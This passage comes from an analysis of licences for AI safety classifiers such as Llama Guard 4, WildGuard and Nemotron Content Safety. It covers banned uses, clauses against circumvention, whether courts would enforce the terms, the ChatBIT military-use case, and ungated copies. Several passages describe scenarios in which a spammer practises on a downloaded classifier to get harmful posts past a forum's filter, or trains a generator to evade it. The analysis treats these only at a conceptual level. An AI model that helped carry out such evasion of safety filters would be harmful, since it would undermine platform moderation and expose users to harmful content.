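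## What the licences permit and forbid

IBBIS can write a separate agreement for each researcher, but a developer with thousands of users needs one standard licence, which people accept by clicking a button or by using the files. Licences for safety classifiers range from banning all sharing to imposing almost no conditions. The lawyers who drafted the restrictive ones seem to have been thinking mostly of chatbots, so the terms often don't cover the ways people could misuse a classifier.

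### AI2's licence for high-risk artefacts

AI2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024) is a strict licence that covers models and datasets AI2 considers high-risk, but not code. Users may install, run and alter these artefacts for internal purposes, but may not distribute them or anything derived from them.

AI2's definition of distribution includes running the model as a hosted service. If AI2 released a safety classifier on these terms, a university could use it in several departments but couldn't send it to a co-author elsewhere or put a demonstration on the web. A company could probably filter messages on its own site, because its customers wouldn't have access to the classifier itself. It couldn't offer filtering to other sites, and neither could a charity, even for free. The licence doesn't ban commercial use as such, so a company has the same rights to internal use as a university.

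The ban on distribution also covers derived models, including models trained only on the artefact's outputs. Suppose a firm runs a million posts through the classifier and trains a smaller model on the labels. The new model contains none of the original weights, but AI2 counts it as a derivative if the firm trained it to "perform similarly" to the original. Without this rule, anyone could copy the classifier's behaviour and publish the copy.

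The words "perform similarly" leave a gap, though. A spammer could use the classifier's outputs to train a text generator that evades it, and the generator might not count as a derivative because it performs a different task. Reporting the classifier's error rates in an audit should not breach the licence either, since error rates are neither the artefact nor a model trained to imitate it.

AI2 also claims ownership of the derivatives its users make. If a platform retrained the classifier on its own posts, AI2 would own the result, and the platform could never sell or share it. Under AI2's looser *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024), users own their derivatives and may distribute them if they pass on the limits on use. Before releasing a derivative, they must tell AI2 what it is for, and AI2 may publish the answer. Both licences ban the same purposes, so AI2's risk rating affects who can get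 a copy but not what they may use it for.

If a user commits a material breach of the high-risk licence, AI2 can send a written notice and end the licence unless the user fixes the problem within 30 days. If the licence ends, the user must delete every copy. When the breach concerns a banned purpose, AI2 can also publish a prominent notice naming the violation, and the user agrees in advance that AI2 may seek a court order if the violation continues. Neither of these two remedies covers someone who only shares the files, which is odd in a licence whose main restriction is on sharing. The 30-day deadline is also little use once the weights are on a public forum.

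### Banned purposes

Developers can't supervise downloaded weights, so many attach a list of banned uses, as Google did with Gemma, its family of open models. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) explains that a lack of restrictions can raise risks "in the hands of a malicious actor".

AI2's short list of banned uses includes military weapons and surveillance, live biometric identification by police in public places, and unlabelled machine-written content. AI2 also bans predicting that a particular person will commit a crime, with "text profiling" as an example, so police couldn't use a threat classifier to pick out future offenders. A platform that deleted posts automatically would need safeguards against harmful mistakes. But AI2 doesn't list evasion, collecting harmful material or censorship. A civilian ministry could have its staff use the classifier to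 find and remove criticism of the government without clearly breaking any of these rules.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), part of the Llama 4 licence, has a longer list. It bans spam, fraud, harassment and acquiring child-exploitation material, so using Llama Guard 4 to build a collection of such material is a clear breach. It also bans collecting or inferring sensitive information about people, unless the law gives the user a right to do so. This exception makes the rule weak against a government, which can pass a law giving itself that right. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is stricter on this point. It bans "tracking or monitoring people without their consent", with no exception for lawful monitoring.

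Much of what these lists forbid is already a crime, and a licence is unlikely to deter someone willing to commit fraud. Purpose limits matter more for legal activities, such as military surveillance. Lawyers at a company that sells software to armies will read the licence, because the company has contracts and a reputation to protect.

### Passing a model on

Meta lets people redistribute Llama 4 models, including Llama Guard 4, if they include a copy of the agreement and an attribution notice, and display the words "Built with Llama". Users own the changes they make. However, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before Llama 4 came out needs separate permission from Meta, which can refuse.

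A firm may also train its own filter on Llama Guard 4's labels. If it releases the filter, the filter's name must begin with "Llama", but it doesn't have to credit Meta if it keeps the filter private. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences didn't allow people to train other models on those models' outputs, but Meta relaxed this from Llama 3.1 onwards.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) require anyone who distributes Gemma or a derived model to include Google's use restrictions in their agreement with the next user. The terms cover older Gemma models, while Gemma 4 has a separate licence. As with AI2, offering a hosted service counts as distribution, and a model trained on Gemma's outputs to behave like Gemma counts as a derivative. Developers often call this kind of licence a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lets people share the model freely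 as long as a list of banned uses goes with it. AI2's low-risk licence works similarly.

These inherited restrictions can make a licence look more generous than it is. The chipmaker NVIDIA made one of its safety classifiers by retraining a small Gemma 3 model. The Nemotron Open Model License from NVIDIA (2025) allows commercial use and redistribution, bans no purposes, and is irrevocable unless the user sues someone for patent or copyright infringement over the model. But *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model*, the classifier's documentation page, also lists Google's terms and prohibited uses for Gemma. Someone who used the classifier for spam would therefore break Google's rules but not NVIDIA's. Google can end its licence for any breach and require the user to delete derived models too, so a user could lose the right to keep the classifier even while NVIDIA's licence remained in force.

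The contrast is sharper in the next version, from June 2026. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) replaces the company's own licence with OpenMDW-1.1, a standard licence from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. The licence, reproduced in full in Dolan's *For Approval* (2026), lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" and disclaims any control over outputs. Gemma's restrictions still apply because NVIDIA started from the same Gemma model. OpenMDW leaves users to work out whether anyone else has rights in the model, so a small platform that reads only the first licence on the page could easily miss Gemma's terms.

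NVIDIA adopted OpenMDW partly for simplicity. NVIDIA's Kari Briski called it a "simpler, more consistent standard" for open models in the Linux Foundation's announcement (2026). Classifiers will benefit fully only when developers build them on base models that have no extra terms.

### Clauses on bypassing safeguards

AI2's "No Circumvention" clause forbids circumventing "the requirements in this Section 2", the part of the licence that bars distribution and certain uses. A company would break the clause by, for example, getting a partner abroad to carry out a banned project on its behalf. The clause doesn't mention evading a classifier, so someone with a lawful copy could practise getting harmful posts past it without breaking this clause.

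Meta's ban is much wider. Users may not use Llama 4 to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". The ban isn't limited to Meta's own safety measures, so it probably covers a spammer who practises on Llama Guard 4 to get past a forum's filter.

Read literally, the ban also applies to honest researchers, because it has no exception for testing. But Meta warns on Llama Guard 4's page that attacks might bypass the classifier, and it invites people to report vulnerabilities, which would be hard to find without trying to bypass it. Meta is unlikely to pursue someone for accepting this invitation. A cautious university could also ask first, since Meta considers requests for otherwise prohibited uses case by case.

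Google bans "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters", but lists this as an example of dangerous, illegal or malicious activity. A researcher who tests a filter to improve it can argue that the work is none of those things. Meta could make its clause clearer by adding a similar condition.

NVIDIA's Open Model License Agreement (2025) automatically ends a user's rights if they bypass or weaken a safety guardrail "contained in the Model" without adding a similar replacement suited to their use. An earlier version had no exception for replacements. The agreement covers at least one safety classifier, which NVIDIA describes in *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* as good at enforcing a customer's own written policy.

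The clause fits a chatbot, which may contain a guardrail, better than a classifier, which is itself a guardrail for another system. It probably doesn't apply to a spammer who rewords a post, because rewording doesn't change the classifier. It could apply to a platform that retrains the classifier to ignore a whole category of harm. The exception for replacements helps a medical forum that needs to allow frank discussion of drugs, because the forum is using the classifier as NVIDIA intended.

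The table gives the most likely reading of each clause for someone with a licensed copy. It leaves out other terms that person might break, such as a ban on spam.

| Conduct | AI2's high-risk licence | Llama 4 | Gemma | NVIDIA's October 2025 licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spammer practises on the copy to beat a forum's filter | Not caught | Caught | Caught | Probably not caught |
| A platform retrains the copy to ignore a category it allows | Not caught | Possibly caught | Probably not caught | Caught unless a suitable replacement is in place |
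| A researcher attacks the copy to measure its weaknesses | Not caught | Caught if read literally | Probably not caught | Possibly caught |
| A user hires a partner to do something the licence bans | Caught | Possibly caught | Probably not caught | Not caught |

NVIDIA seems to be moving away from such clauses. OpenMDW, the licence for Nemotron 3 Content Safety, and the general-purpose Open Model Agreement that NVIDIA (2026) released in April all omit them. Omitting them removes little protection, because most evasion doesn't require a copy of the classifier. For example, someone who keeps rewording a post until it appears on a forum has accepted the forum's rules but has probably never seen the classifier's licence.

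### WildGuard's form and its licence

The terms on WildGuard's access form don't match its licence. The form has a checkbox for promising to use WildGuard "for research purposes", but the licence is the open-source Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and redistribution. AI2 also recommends WildGuard for content moderation, which is mostly done by businesses.

Apache 2.0 allows a small company to run WildGuard on its website, but doing so may break the promise of research use that the company made by ticking the box on the access form. The licence also lets it give a copy to another company, which has not seen the form or promised anything. The research condition can therefore stop applying after one legal copy, even if a court would hold the first company to it.

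The form refers to AI2's *Responsible use guidelines* (2024), which make it less clear what is permitted. They describe AI2's tools as "intended for research and educational purposes", but they also list banned uses, such as harassment and fraud, and exempt research from that list. AI2 would have little need for the list if it meant to forbid all non-research uses. The most natural reading is that AI2 hopes people will use WildGuard for research but also accepts its use for ordinary moderation.

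A company's lawyer may not want to rely on that reading when the tick box is much plainer, so the companies that read the terms are the most likely to stay away. The form also labels WildGuard "low risk", the category for which AI2 wrote its own licence with use restrictions. AI2 could have used that licence, or removed the words about research from the form.

### Whom a non-commercial clause stops

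Other research groups have banned commercial use outright. OpenAI did so in its contract with partners studying GPT-2, and Maastricht University does so in its agreements for the escort-advert datasets. Such a clause mostly stops businesses that want to comply, since a fraudster can ignore it as easily as a list of banned purposes.

A non-commercial clause can shut out many honest users. Suppose it deterred 3,000 of the honest applicants in the earlier example, who wanted the classifier for a business, and one of the 20 malicious ones. It would then shut out 3,000 honest people for each malicious person, compared with 83 for the manual reviewer. These figures are made up, but the ratio would be bad under most plausible assumptions because the clause screens for commercial use rather than harmful intent.

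Bans on commercial use hurt small firms most, because a large platform can build its own classifier or negotiate a commercial licence, while a start-up with three employees may have to choose between a worse filter and none. It may also be unclear who counts as commercial, for example when a volunteer forum runs adverts to pay for its server or a charity charges schools for a safety service. If the licence does not define "commercial", careful organisations will tend to assume that the ban applies to them.

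Developers have several reasons for limiting a tool to research. One is safety. Under AI2's guidelines, the public may need more limited versions of some tools, while researchers may get broader access to study problems that affect AI safety. Another is accuracy, as WildGuard's makers warn that its mistakes could let harmful content through. A research group may also not want companies to depend on a model that it has no staff to maintain. Finally, a developer may want to sell commercial licences later, or may have trained the classifier on data with research-only terms.

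These reasons justify some restrictions, but not a complete ban. A developer concerned about accuracy can publish error rates and disclaim any warranty, as nearly all these licences already do. A developer that wants to stop large competitors from using its work for free can set a size limit like Meta's, which is 700 million users and affects only a few very large companies.

A non-commercial clause is most useful against registered companies that do something harmful but legal, such as selling surveillance tools or advice on beating content filters. These companies have offices and customers, so a developer can find them and they have something to lose. But a ban on those services would stop the same companies without stopping a commercial forum that wants to remove threats.

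### The exclusion of EU users

Meta's licences also exclude people because of where they are based. The *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card* describes a classifier that checks conversations containing an image. The classifier's licence doesn't grant its main rights to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there. People in the EU may still use a product that someone else has built with the model.

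Meta's European exclusion is a response to regulation rather than misuse. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* quotes the company's 2024 explanation, which blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The exclusion applies to multimodal models, which handle more than one type of content, such as text and images.

Meta's description of Llama Guard 4 doesn't mention the exclusion, so EU users have to work out from the licence whether it applies. The Llama 4 policy excludes them from "any multimodal models included in Llama 4". Llama Guard 4 is multimodal, since it accepts text and several images at once, and Meta calls it "natively multimodal". The exclusion depends on the type of model, so it would apply to EU users even if they used Llama Guard 4 only for text.

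Llama Guard 4 is less obviously "included in Llama 4". Meta defines Llama 4 as its "foundational large language models" along with related software and weights, and a safety classifier isn't foundational in the usual sense. But Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, one of the main models in the family, and put the Llama 4 licence on its download page. Hugging Face's launch post (2025) also directs readers to the Llama 4 collection for the files.

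A stronger argument is that the licence grants rights only to Llama 4 and its documentation. If Llama Guard 4 weren't part of Llama 4, the licence wouldn't give anyone permission to use it, in Europe or elsewhere. Meta can't have intended that when it attached the licence to the model. The exclusion therefore almost certainly covers Llama Guard 4, and Meta should say so on the model's page, as it did for the earlier classifier.

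Meta's answers to common questions show how the rule works. An American company may use the models in its Berlin office and sell the resulting product throughout the EU. Its Berlin employees may use the models for work but not for their own projects at home. A company based in Berlin may not run the models, but a subsidiary based outside the EU may do so if the German parent takes no part in development or distribution.

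Under Llama Guard 4's licence, a small forum in Berlin can't filter posts with its own copy of the model, but it can pay an American company to do so. The forum would then have to send its users' messages to that company.

How much the forum loses depends on its language. Meta's previous text classifier, Llama Guard 3-8B, isn't multimodal, so the exclusion doesn't cover it. Llama Guard 4 replaced both that model and the earlier image classifier. Meta reports that on English text, Llama Guard 4's recall is 4 percentage points higher than the older text classifier's and its false positive rate is 3 points lower. But averaged over seven other languages, including German, French, Italian and Spanish, its recall is 2 points lower and its false positive rate only 1 point lower. A German forum that checks only text may therefore lose very little by keeping the old model. A forum that needs to check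 images has to use another company's model, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Content Safety, which is available worldwide.

Meta applied Hugging Face's location block to the Llama 3.2 image models, and Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes the notice that appeared. The block depends on where users are, but the legal rule depends on where they live. The block therefore stops an American tourist in Paris who is entitled to use the model, and lets through a Parisian on holiday in New York who isn't.

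Meta no longer applies the exclusion to all its open models. It released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). That licence has no geographical limits. A European developer could retrain Muse Glimmer as a safety classifier, but this would take far more work than downloading Llama Guard 4.

### The terms compared

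| | AI2's high-risk licence | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard | Nemotron 3 Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business use | Internal use only | Allowed, but the largest companies need Meta's permission | Allowed by the licence, though the form asks for a promise of research use | Allowed |
| Banned purposes | A short list, mostly about the military, policing and automation | A long list | None in the licence, but the guidelines ban some uses outside research | None from NVIDIA, but Google's long list applies |
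| Passing on copies | Forbidden, including as a hosted service | Allowed with the agreement and attribution | Allowed with the licence and notices | Allowed if Google's restrictions go with the model |
| Models trained on the outputs | Derivatives if they imitate the original, so nobody may share them | Allowed, with "Llama" at the start of the name if shared | No specific rule | Probably derivatives under Google's terms if they imitate the original |
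| Bypassing safeguards | Only the licence's own requirements are protected | Forbidden | No specific rule | Forbidden by Google's policy |
| How the rights end | After notice of a material breach and 30 days to fix it | Meta may end them after any breach | Patent rights end if the user brings a patent suit over the model | NVIDIA's end after certain lawsuits, and Google may end its own after any breach |
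| Users based in the EU | Allowed | Almost certainly excluded | Allowed | Allowed |

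## Whether licence terms can be enforced

To enforce a licence term, a developer has to notice the breach, find out who committed it, show that the term binds that person, and obtain a remedy such as damages or a court order. The chances multiply, so a developer with an even chance at each step would succeed about 6% of the time.

Developers have rarely tried to enforce their licence terms. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that makers of generative AI had suspended some users' accounts but had never asked a court for damages or an order to stop. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion forbids using it to harass people, and people have repeatedly used it to make sexual images of others without their consent, but Henderson and Lemley knew of no private lawsuit over this. San Francisco's City Attorney did sue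 the owners of websites that misused open models in this way, but under California law rather than the licence. The paper is mainly about chatbots and image generators, but most of its argument also applies to safety classifiers, because their weights are the same kind of file.

### Noticing a breach

Private use of downloaded weights usually goes unnoticed because the developer can't monitor it. A spammer can test 10,000 versions of a message on a laptop without the developer knowing. Only the version that gets through appears on the forum, where it looks like any other post the filter missed.

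Classifiers are even harder to trace than chatbots. A chatbot's text may become public, and someone might then find a watermark in it, a hidden statistical pattern that marks it as coming from a particular model. A classifier's output is usually a single word or number that the user reads and discards, and it is too short to contain a watermark.

Most known licence breaches are ones that people have made public themselves. A company may name the classifier in its sales material, a researcher may describe it in a paper, or somebody may upload a copy under its original name. A developer can find these cases with an ordinary web search, but they give a misleading picture of who breaks licences because they leave out people who conceal their breaches.

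*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) calls the existing tools "severely lacking". Companies already use software that scans programs for open-source code. This software could also help find restricted models, but it is much worse at showing how people use them. McDuff and colleagues want better ways for the public to report violations, and they see promise in watermarks and fingerprints.

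A fingerprint is an unusual response that a developer trains into a model. For example, a classifier could learn to flag one meaningless string of characters as a threat. If a competitor's moderation service flagged the same string, the developer would have good evidence that the service ran on its classifier. This could catch a company that offers a service to the public, but not a spammer who runs the classifier on a private laptop, where the developer can't test it.

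Developers might also try to disable a model for uses its licence forbids, so that compliance no longer depends on the user. This could suit a chatbot, which can still write emails without knowledge of weapons. But a classifier that no longer recognised extremist propaganda would be useless both to someone collecting it and to the platforms trying to remove it.

A developer that does notice a breach may still not know whom to blame, because an access gate's records can be false or incomplete.

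### Contract and copyright

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, while copyright binds everyone. Suppose a university accepts a licence that forbids sharing a classifier, a student posts the weights on a forum, and a spammer downloads them. The developer has a contract claim against the university or perhaps the student, but not against the spammer, who never agreed to the licence. If copyright protected the weights, the spammer would infringe it by copying them, even without having seen the licence.

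Open-source licences depend on this difference. They give everyone permission to copy a work on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks the conditions loses that permission and becomes an infringer. If there is no copyright in the work, nobody needs permission to copy it, so losing the permission does not make anyone an infringer.

Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled. Henderson and Lemley think it probably doesn't in the United States, for two reasons. First, American copyright requires a human author. A developer chooses the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the individual numbers. The US Copyright Office has compared prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, which doesn't make the customer the author, and Henderson and Lemley see training a model as similar. Second, copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation,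 and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

Copyright protects compiled software, even though no human writes the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled software because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original.

Their reply is persuasive, but a developer could look for protection elsewhere. Copyright can cover a collection of data if someone selected or arranged it creatively. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this helps a company that trains on most of the web. The maker of a classifier may have a better claim, because people often choose and label its training examples one by one. But the claim would cover only the collection, so the developer would have to show that the weights are substantially similar to it, which would be difficult. Copyright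 probably does protect the software that runs the weights, but users can easily switch to another program.

Recent official decisions haven't settled whether copyright protects a trained classifier. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, the Copyright Office said in January 2025 that work created with some human involvement may be protected, but work created with none is not. Training a classifier involves many human decisions, so there are arguments both for and against protection.

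The Decoder reports that a Munich court and the UK's High Court disagree about whether a model's weights can be an illegal copy of the works it was trained on. If the Munich court is right, a songwriter whose lyrics are in the weights has a claim against the developer, but that doesn't give the developer any rights over its users. Developers also have a good reason not to argue that their weights store copyrighted works, because the people suing them argue the same thing.

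### When a contract is enough

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract and show that the user agreed to the terms. American courts generally enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking a button, but are much more sceptical of terms that were only posted on a website. An access gate helps even if nobody reads the applications, because it records that a particular account holder accepted the terms. But Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and whoever downloads such a copy may never have seen the original terms.

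A usage policy published separately from the licence is weaker still. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 85% stated a licence but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, have such a policy, but their pages and licences don't mention it. Most of them use Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights without requiring the user to accept anything. Chae and colleagues argue that a licence like this often overrides the policy. WildGuard's promise of research use has a similar problem, although its users do tick a box to accept it.

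In the United States, a contract can be unenforceable even if someone clearly accepted it. Under a doctrine called preemption, federal copyright law bars states from creating equivalent rights. State law governs contracts, so some courts refuse to enforce one whose main effect is to stop people copying something that copyright leaves free to copy.

The courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had copied its content in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that it was trying to use a contract to control copying. In 1996, by contrast, the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a licence's ban on the commercial use of a database of telephone listings.

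Henderson and Lemley use such cases to estimate which AI terms would survive:

- Bans on training a competing model on the outputs are the most likely to fail, because they restrict copying and competition.
- Bans on commercial use might survive in a court that follows the Chicago decision, but probably not in New York.
- Bans on specific harmful uses, such as impersonating someone, have the best chance, because they protect privacy or safety and don't just control copying.

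If this is right, it weakens the protection that licences give developers of sensitive classifiers. AI2's high-risk licence relies mainly on its ban on distribution, which covers models trained on the classifier's outputs. Such terms are among the most exposed to preemption. The licence's limits on military and policing uses have a better legal basis, but a developer is less likely to notice breaches of them.

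Signed agreements with known people are probably much safer. Maastricht University and IBBIS know who has their restricted material, and each recipient has signed an agreement written to govern that access. If a recipient posts the files online, the university knows whom to sue, although it can't enforce the agreement against a stranger who downloads them.

### Getting a remedy

A developer that proves a breach of the licence may not win much. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate for a loss, and it is hard to say what a developer has lost when someone misuses a classifier it gave away. A court could order the user to delete the weights, but the developer would have trouble checking that no copy remained.

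Large AI companies have another reason not to sue. Many of them trained their models on websites whose terms forbid it, and they are defending lawsuits over this. If Google persuaded a court to enforce terms of use strictly, a website owner could cite the decision against Google. This may partly explain the lack of lawsuits, though the cost of suing is probably enough to deter a university.

Laws against hacking offer little help with misuse of the weights. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to a computer system don't break the main federal hacking law just by using that access in a forbidden way. Another US law forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office says that getting round an AI model's safeguards doesn't count. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* explains a December 2025 ruling by a federal judge in New York that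 a company didn't break the digital-lock law by ignoring robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors what not to collect from a website but doesn't block them.

Hugging Face won't release a gated file without a valid access token, so someone who steals a token to download a classifier is at greater legal risk, under hacking law, than someone who obtains the classifier properly and then breaks the licence. A claim under hacking law also doesn't depend on copyright in the weights.

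Henderson and Lemley do not regret that most terms may be unenforceable, because they dislike private companies making rules for the public and would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly. However, American legislatures can't ban some things that a licence could forbid, including much hate speech.

A legislature can also strengthen licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of certain generative models to make licensees keep a feature that labels content as AI-made, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. The licensee must then stop using the model. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much if the licence is unenforceable. But the statute itself imposes the duty to stop, so it may work better than the same duty in a contract.

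### How many models have restrictions, and who follows them

McDuff and colleagues have the best figures on how common use restrictions are. They looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Licences with use restrictions accounted for 12.1% and ordinary open-source licences for 61.5%. These must be shares of the licensed models, because fewer than 40% of all the models had a licence.

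The same study also examined an online tool that builds a licence from ten compulsory restrictions and up to 15 optional ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025, people used it to make 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. The most popular type allowed only research use. Users often chose optional clauses on disinformation, but chose those on warfare and physical injury less often. About half of the users customised the list of restrictions.

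These figures show that developers choose to restrict how people use their models, but not whether anyone complies. Measuring compliance would require finding out what a sample of users actually did with the models, which is hidden when the use is private. A survey of companies might give a rough estimate, although companies that had broken a licence would have a reason not to answer.

Developers change their minds about restrictions. Stable Diffusion's licence went from restricted to open-source and back again. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released the later R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. AI2 first released Dolma, a collection of training text, under one of its ImpACT licences, then switched to an open data licence. The change allowed AI2 to release its OLMo language models, trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0.

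McDuff and colleagues think these changes reflect uncertainty about terms that nobody has standardised or tested in court. The changes also weaken the restrictions in practice, because anyone planning a banned use can choose a version that allows it.

Interviews from 2026 suggest that this uncertainty has continued. For *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) spoke to 20 people about what would make an AI system a public good. One warned that responsible-use licences hadn't been properly tested in court and could create a "false sense of security" (a phrase Henderson and Lemley had used a year earlier), because developers may assume that users are obeying them. Another thought that weights might fall outside both copyright and European database rights, which would make a licence hard to enforce consistently around the world. These are the views of two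 people, but they are consistent with the legal research.

The second interviewee also objected to vague terms. Even a reasonable rule like "don't break the law" forces a careful user to ask the developer which country's law it means. This is a problem for a classifier that platforms in dozens of countries use to judge speech, because a post that one country protects may be a crime in another.

### Llama and the Chinese military

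The best-known breach of a model licence involves Meta's Llama, whose terms banned military use and espionage. In November 2024 the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The team had retrained a Llama model on military dialogues to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and informing operational decisions. Meta called the army's use of its models "unauthorized", but Reuters noted that the company had limited ways to enforce its terms.

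It is unclear which licence terms applied. Reuters identifies the base model as Llama 2 but dates it to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. Llama 2 came out that July, and anyone who downloaded it from Meta had to accept its terms. Meta had planned to give the first LLaMA only to researchers it approved individually, according to GovConExec, but the weights leaked, so a team using that version may never have accepted any terms. The researchers' employers also belong to a foreign state, which would be very hard to sue over a click-through licence.

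It is also unclear how much harm was done. The researchers trained ChatBIT on only 100,000 military dialogues, and Reuters couldn't confirm what it was capable of or whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, questioned whether so little data could add much. She had an interest in saying so, but the point is reasonable.

ChatBIT wasn't the only example. Two researchers at a state-owned Chinese aircraft company described using Llama 2 to train electronic warfare strategies, and another paper described using Llama to process large amounts of data for the police. Of the three, the police project is closest to the misuse people fear from safety classifiers, since it involves a government sorting information about people.

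Within days of the Reuters story, Meta relaxed its ban for the United States. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) announced that Llama would be available to American agencies and contractors working on national security. According to Fortune (2024), Scale AI, a contractor in which Meta had invested, was adapting it to plan operations and identify "adversaries' vulnerabilities". Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* reports that Meta gave similar access to the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. ChatBIT may not have caused the change, since arrangements with so many contractors probably took longer than a few days.

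Özcan and colleagues conclude from the case that licence terms give "little practical security" once weights are public. That is fair of the Chinese army, on which the ban seems to have had no effect. But the ban does seem to have made American defence contractors wait for permission, since Meta would have had little need to announce an exception if they had felt free to ignore it.

### When a penalty deters

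The difference between the two groups follows from a simple calculation. Someone who thinks only about money will break a licence if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is

chance of detection × chance of enforcement × penalty

The chance of enforcement here is the chance that a developer who has noticed a breach identifies the person responsible and succeeds in imposing the penalty. The invented figures below compare a company that wants to sell a moderation service built on a research-only classifier with an anonymous attacker who wants to practise evasion on it.

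| Illustrative figures | Company | Anonymous attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the breach | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Chance of detection | 30% | 1% |
| Chance of enforcement once detected | 40% | 2% |
| Penalty | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected penalty | $60,000 | $100 |
| Better choice | Obey the licence | Break it |

The company stands to lose $20,000 on average by breaking the licence, while the attacker stands to gain $4,900. Harsher terms wouldn't deter the attacker, because at these odds the penalty would have to exceed $25 million, which few individuals could pay. Better tracking wouldn't be enough either, since making detection ten times as likely would raise the expected penalty to only $1,000.

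The same formula applies to ChatBIT. Its developers published a paper, so detection was effectively certain, but the chance of enforcement was close to zero, and so was the expected penalty.

The company's decision depends heavily on what it thinks a court would do. If a judge threw out a similar clause and the chance of enforcement fell from 40% to 10%, the expected penalty would drop to $15,000 and the company would do better to break the licence. A developer with an untested licence therefore takes a risk by trying to enforce it in court. Cautious companies may treat the clause as valid as long as nobody knows whether it is.

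A business publicly accused of breaking licence terms can lose customers and have to pay lawyers' fees, even if no court rules against it. Henderson and Lemley point out that a business may give in to avoid a long lawsuit that it would probably win. They have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, though none had gone to court. These pressures don't work on an anonymous attacker, who has no customers to lose and can't be sent a legal threat.

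### What licences can still do

Most organisations don't assess whether a licence could be enforced each time they download a model. A company's lawyers may refuse any model whose terms they don't like, and a university may tell its staff to follow the licence. Some people obey out of principle. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them. They also mention a news report that a prominent researcher left Google because he believed it had trained a model on ChatGPT's outputs, though Google denied having done so.

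A licence can also help a hosting site decide what to remove. Sites such as Hugging Face can take down files under their own rules, without a court order. If someone uploads a copy of a restricted classifier, the developer can point to the clause that forbids sharing, and the site can act without deciding whether copyright protects weights. Removal won't erase existing copies, but it makes new ones harder to find, especially for casual users.

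These are good reasons to have a licence, but they apply mainly to people who were unlikely to do serious harm. Stinckwich and colleagues sensibly conclude that responsible-use licences should add to other kinds of oversight rather than replace them.

Restrictive terms also impede research into flaws, because some of the researchers who do it obey the terms. Henderson and Lemley criticise Meta's ban on circumventing safety measures for lacking an exception for good-faith research, and report that AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, go further than adding exceptions and propose voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that include many unenforceable ones.

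For safety classifiers, an exception for research would be an easy improvement. It would let universities test the classifier without asking their lawyers first. An attacker might claim to be a researcher, but the expected penalty is only about $100 even without the exception, so the developer would lose almost no deterrence.

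## Copies, leaks and derived models

An access gate covers only the page it is on. Someone who gets a classifier's weights through the gate can put them on another page, and that page has no form unless its owner switches one on. Restricted weights spread in four ways:

- permitted re-uploads, which licences such as Apache 2.0 and Meta's Llama 4 licence allow on certain conditions
- forbidden re-uploads, where someone publishes a copy against the licence or ignores its conditions
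- leaks, where somebody passes on weights that the developer gave only to selected people
- derived models, including new models trained on the original's outputs

### Copies of Llama Guard

Meta keeps Llama Guard 4 behind an access form, and the official page showed 76,428 monthly downloads in May 2026. An account called Project llama offers the same classifier without a form. Its Hugging Face page, *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, showed 209 monthly downloads in July 2026.

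The official page therefore had about 366 times as many downloads as the copy. Most users seem to go through the gate, despite an ungated copy on the same site. The two counts come from different months and measure downloads rather than people, but neither problem is likely to explain such a wide gap.

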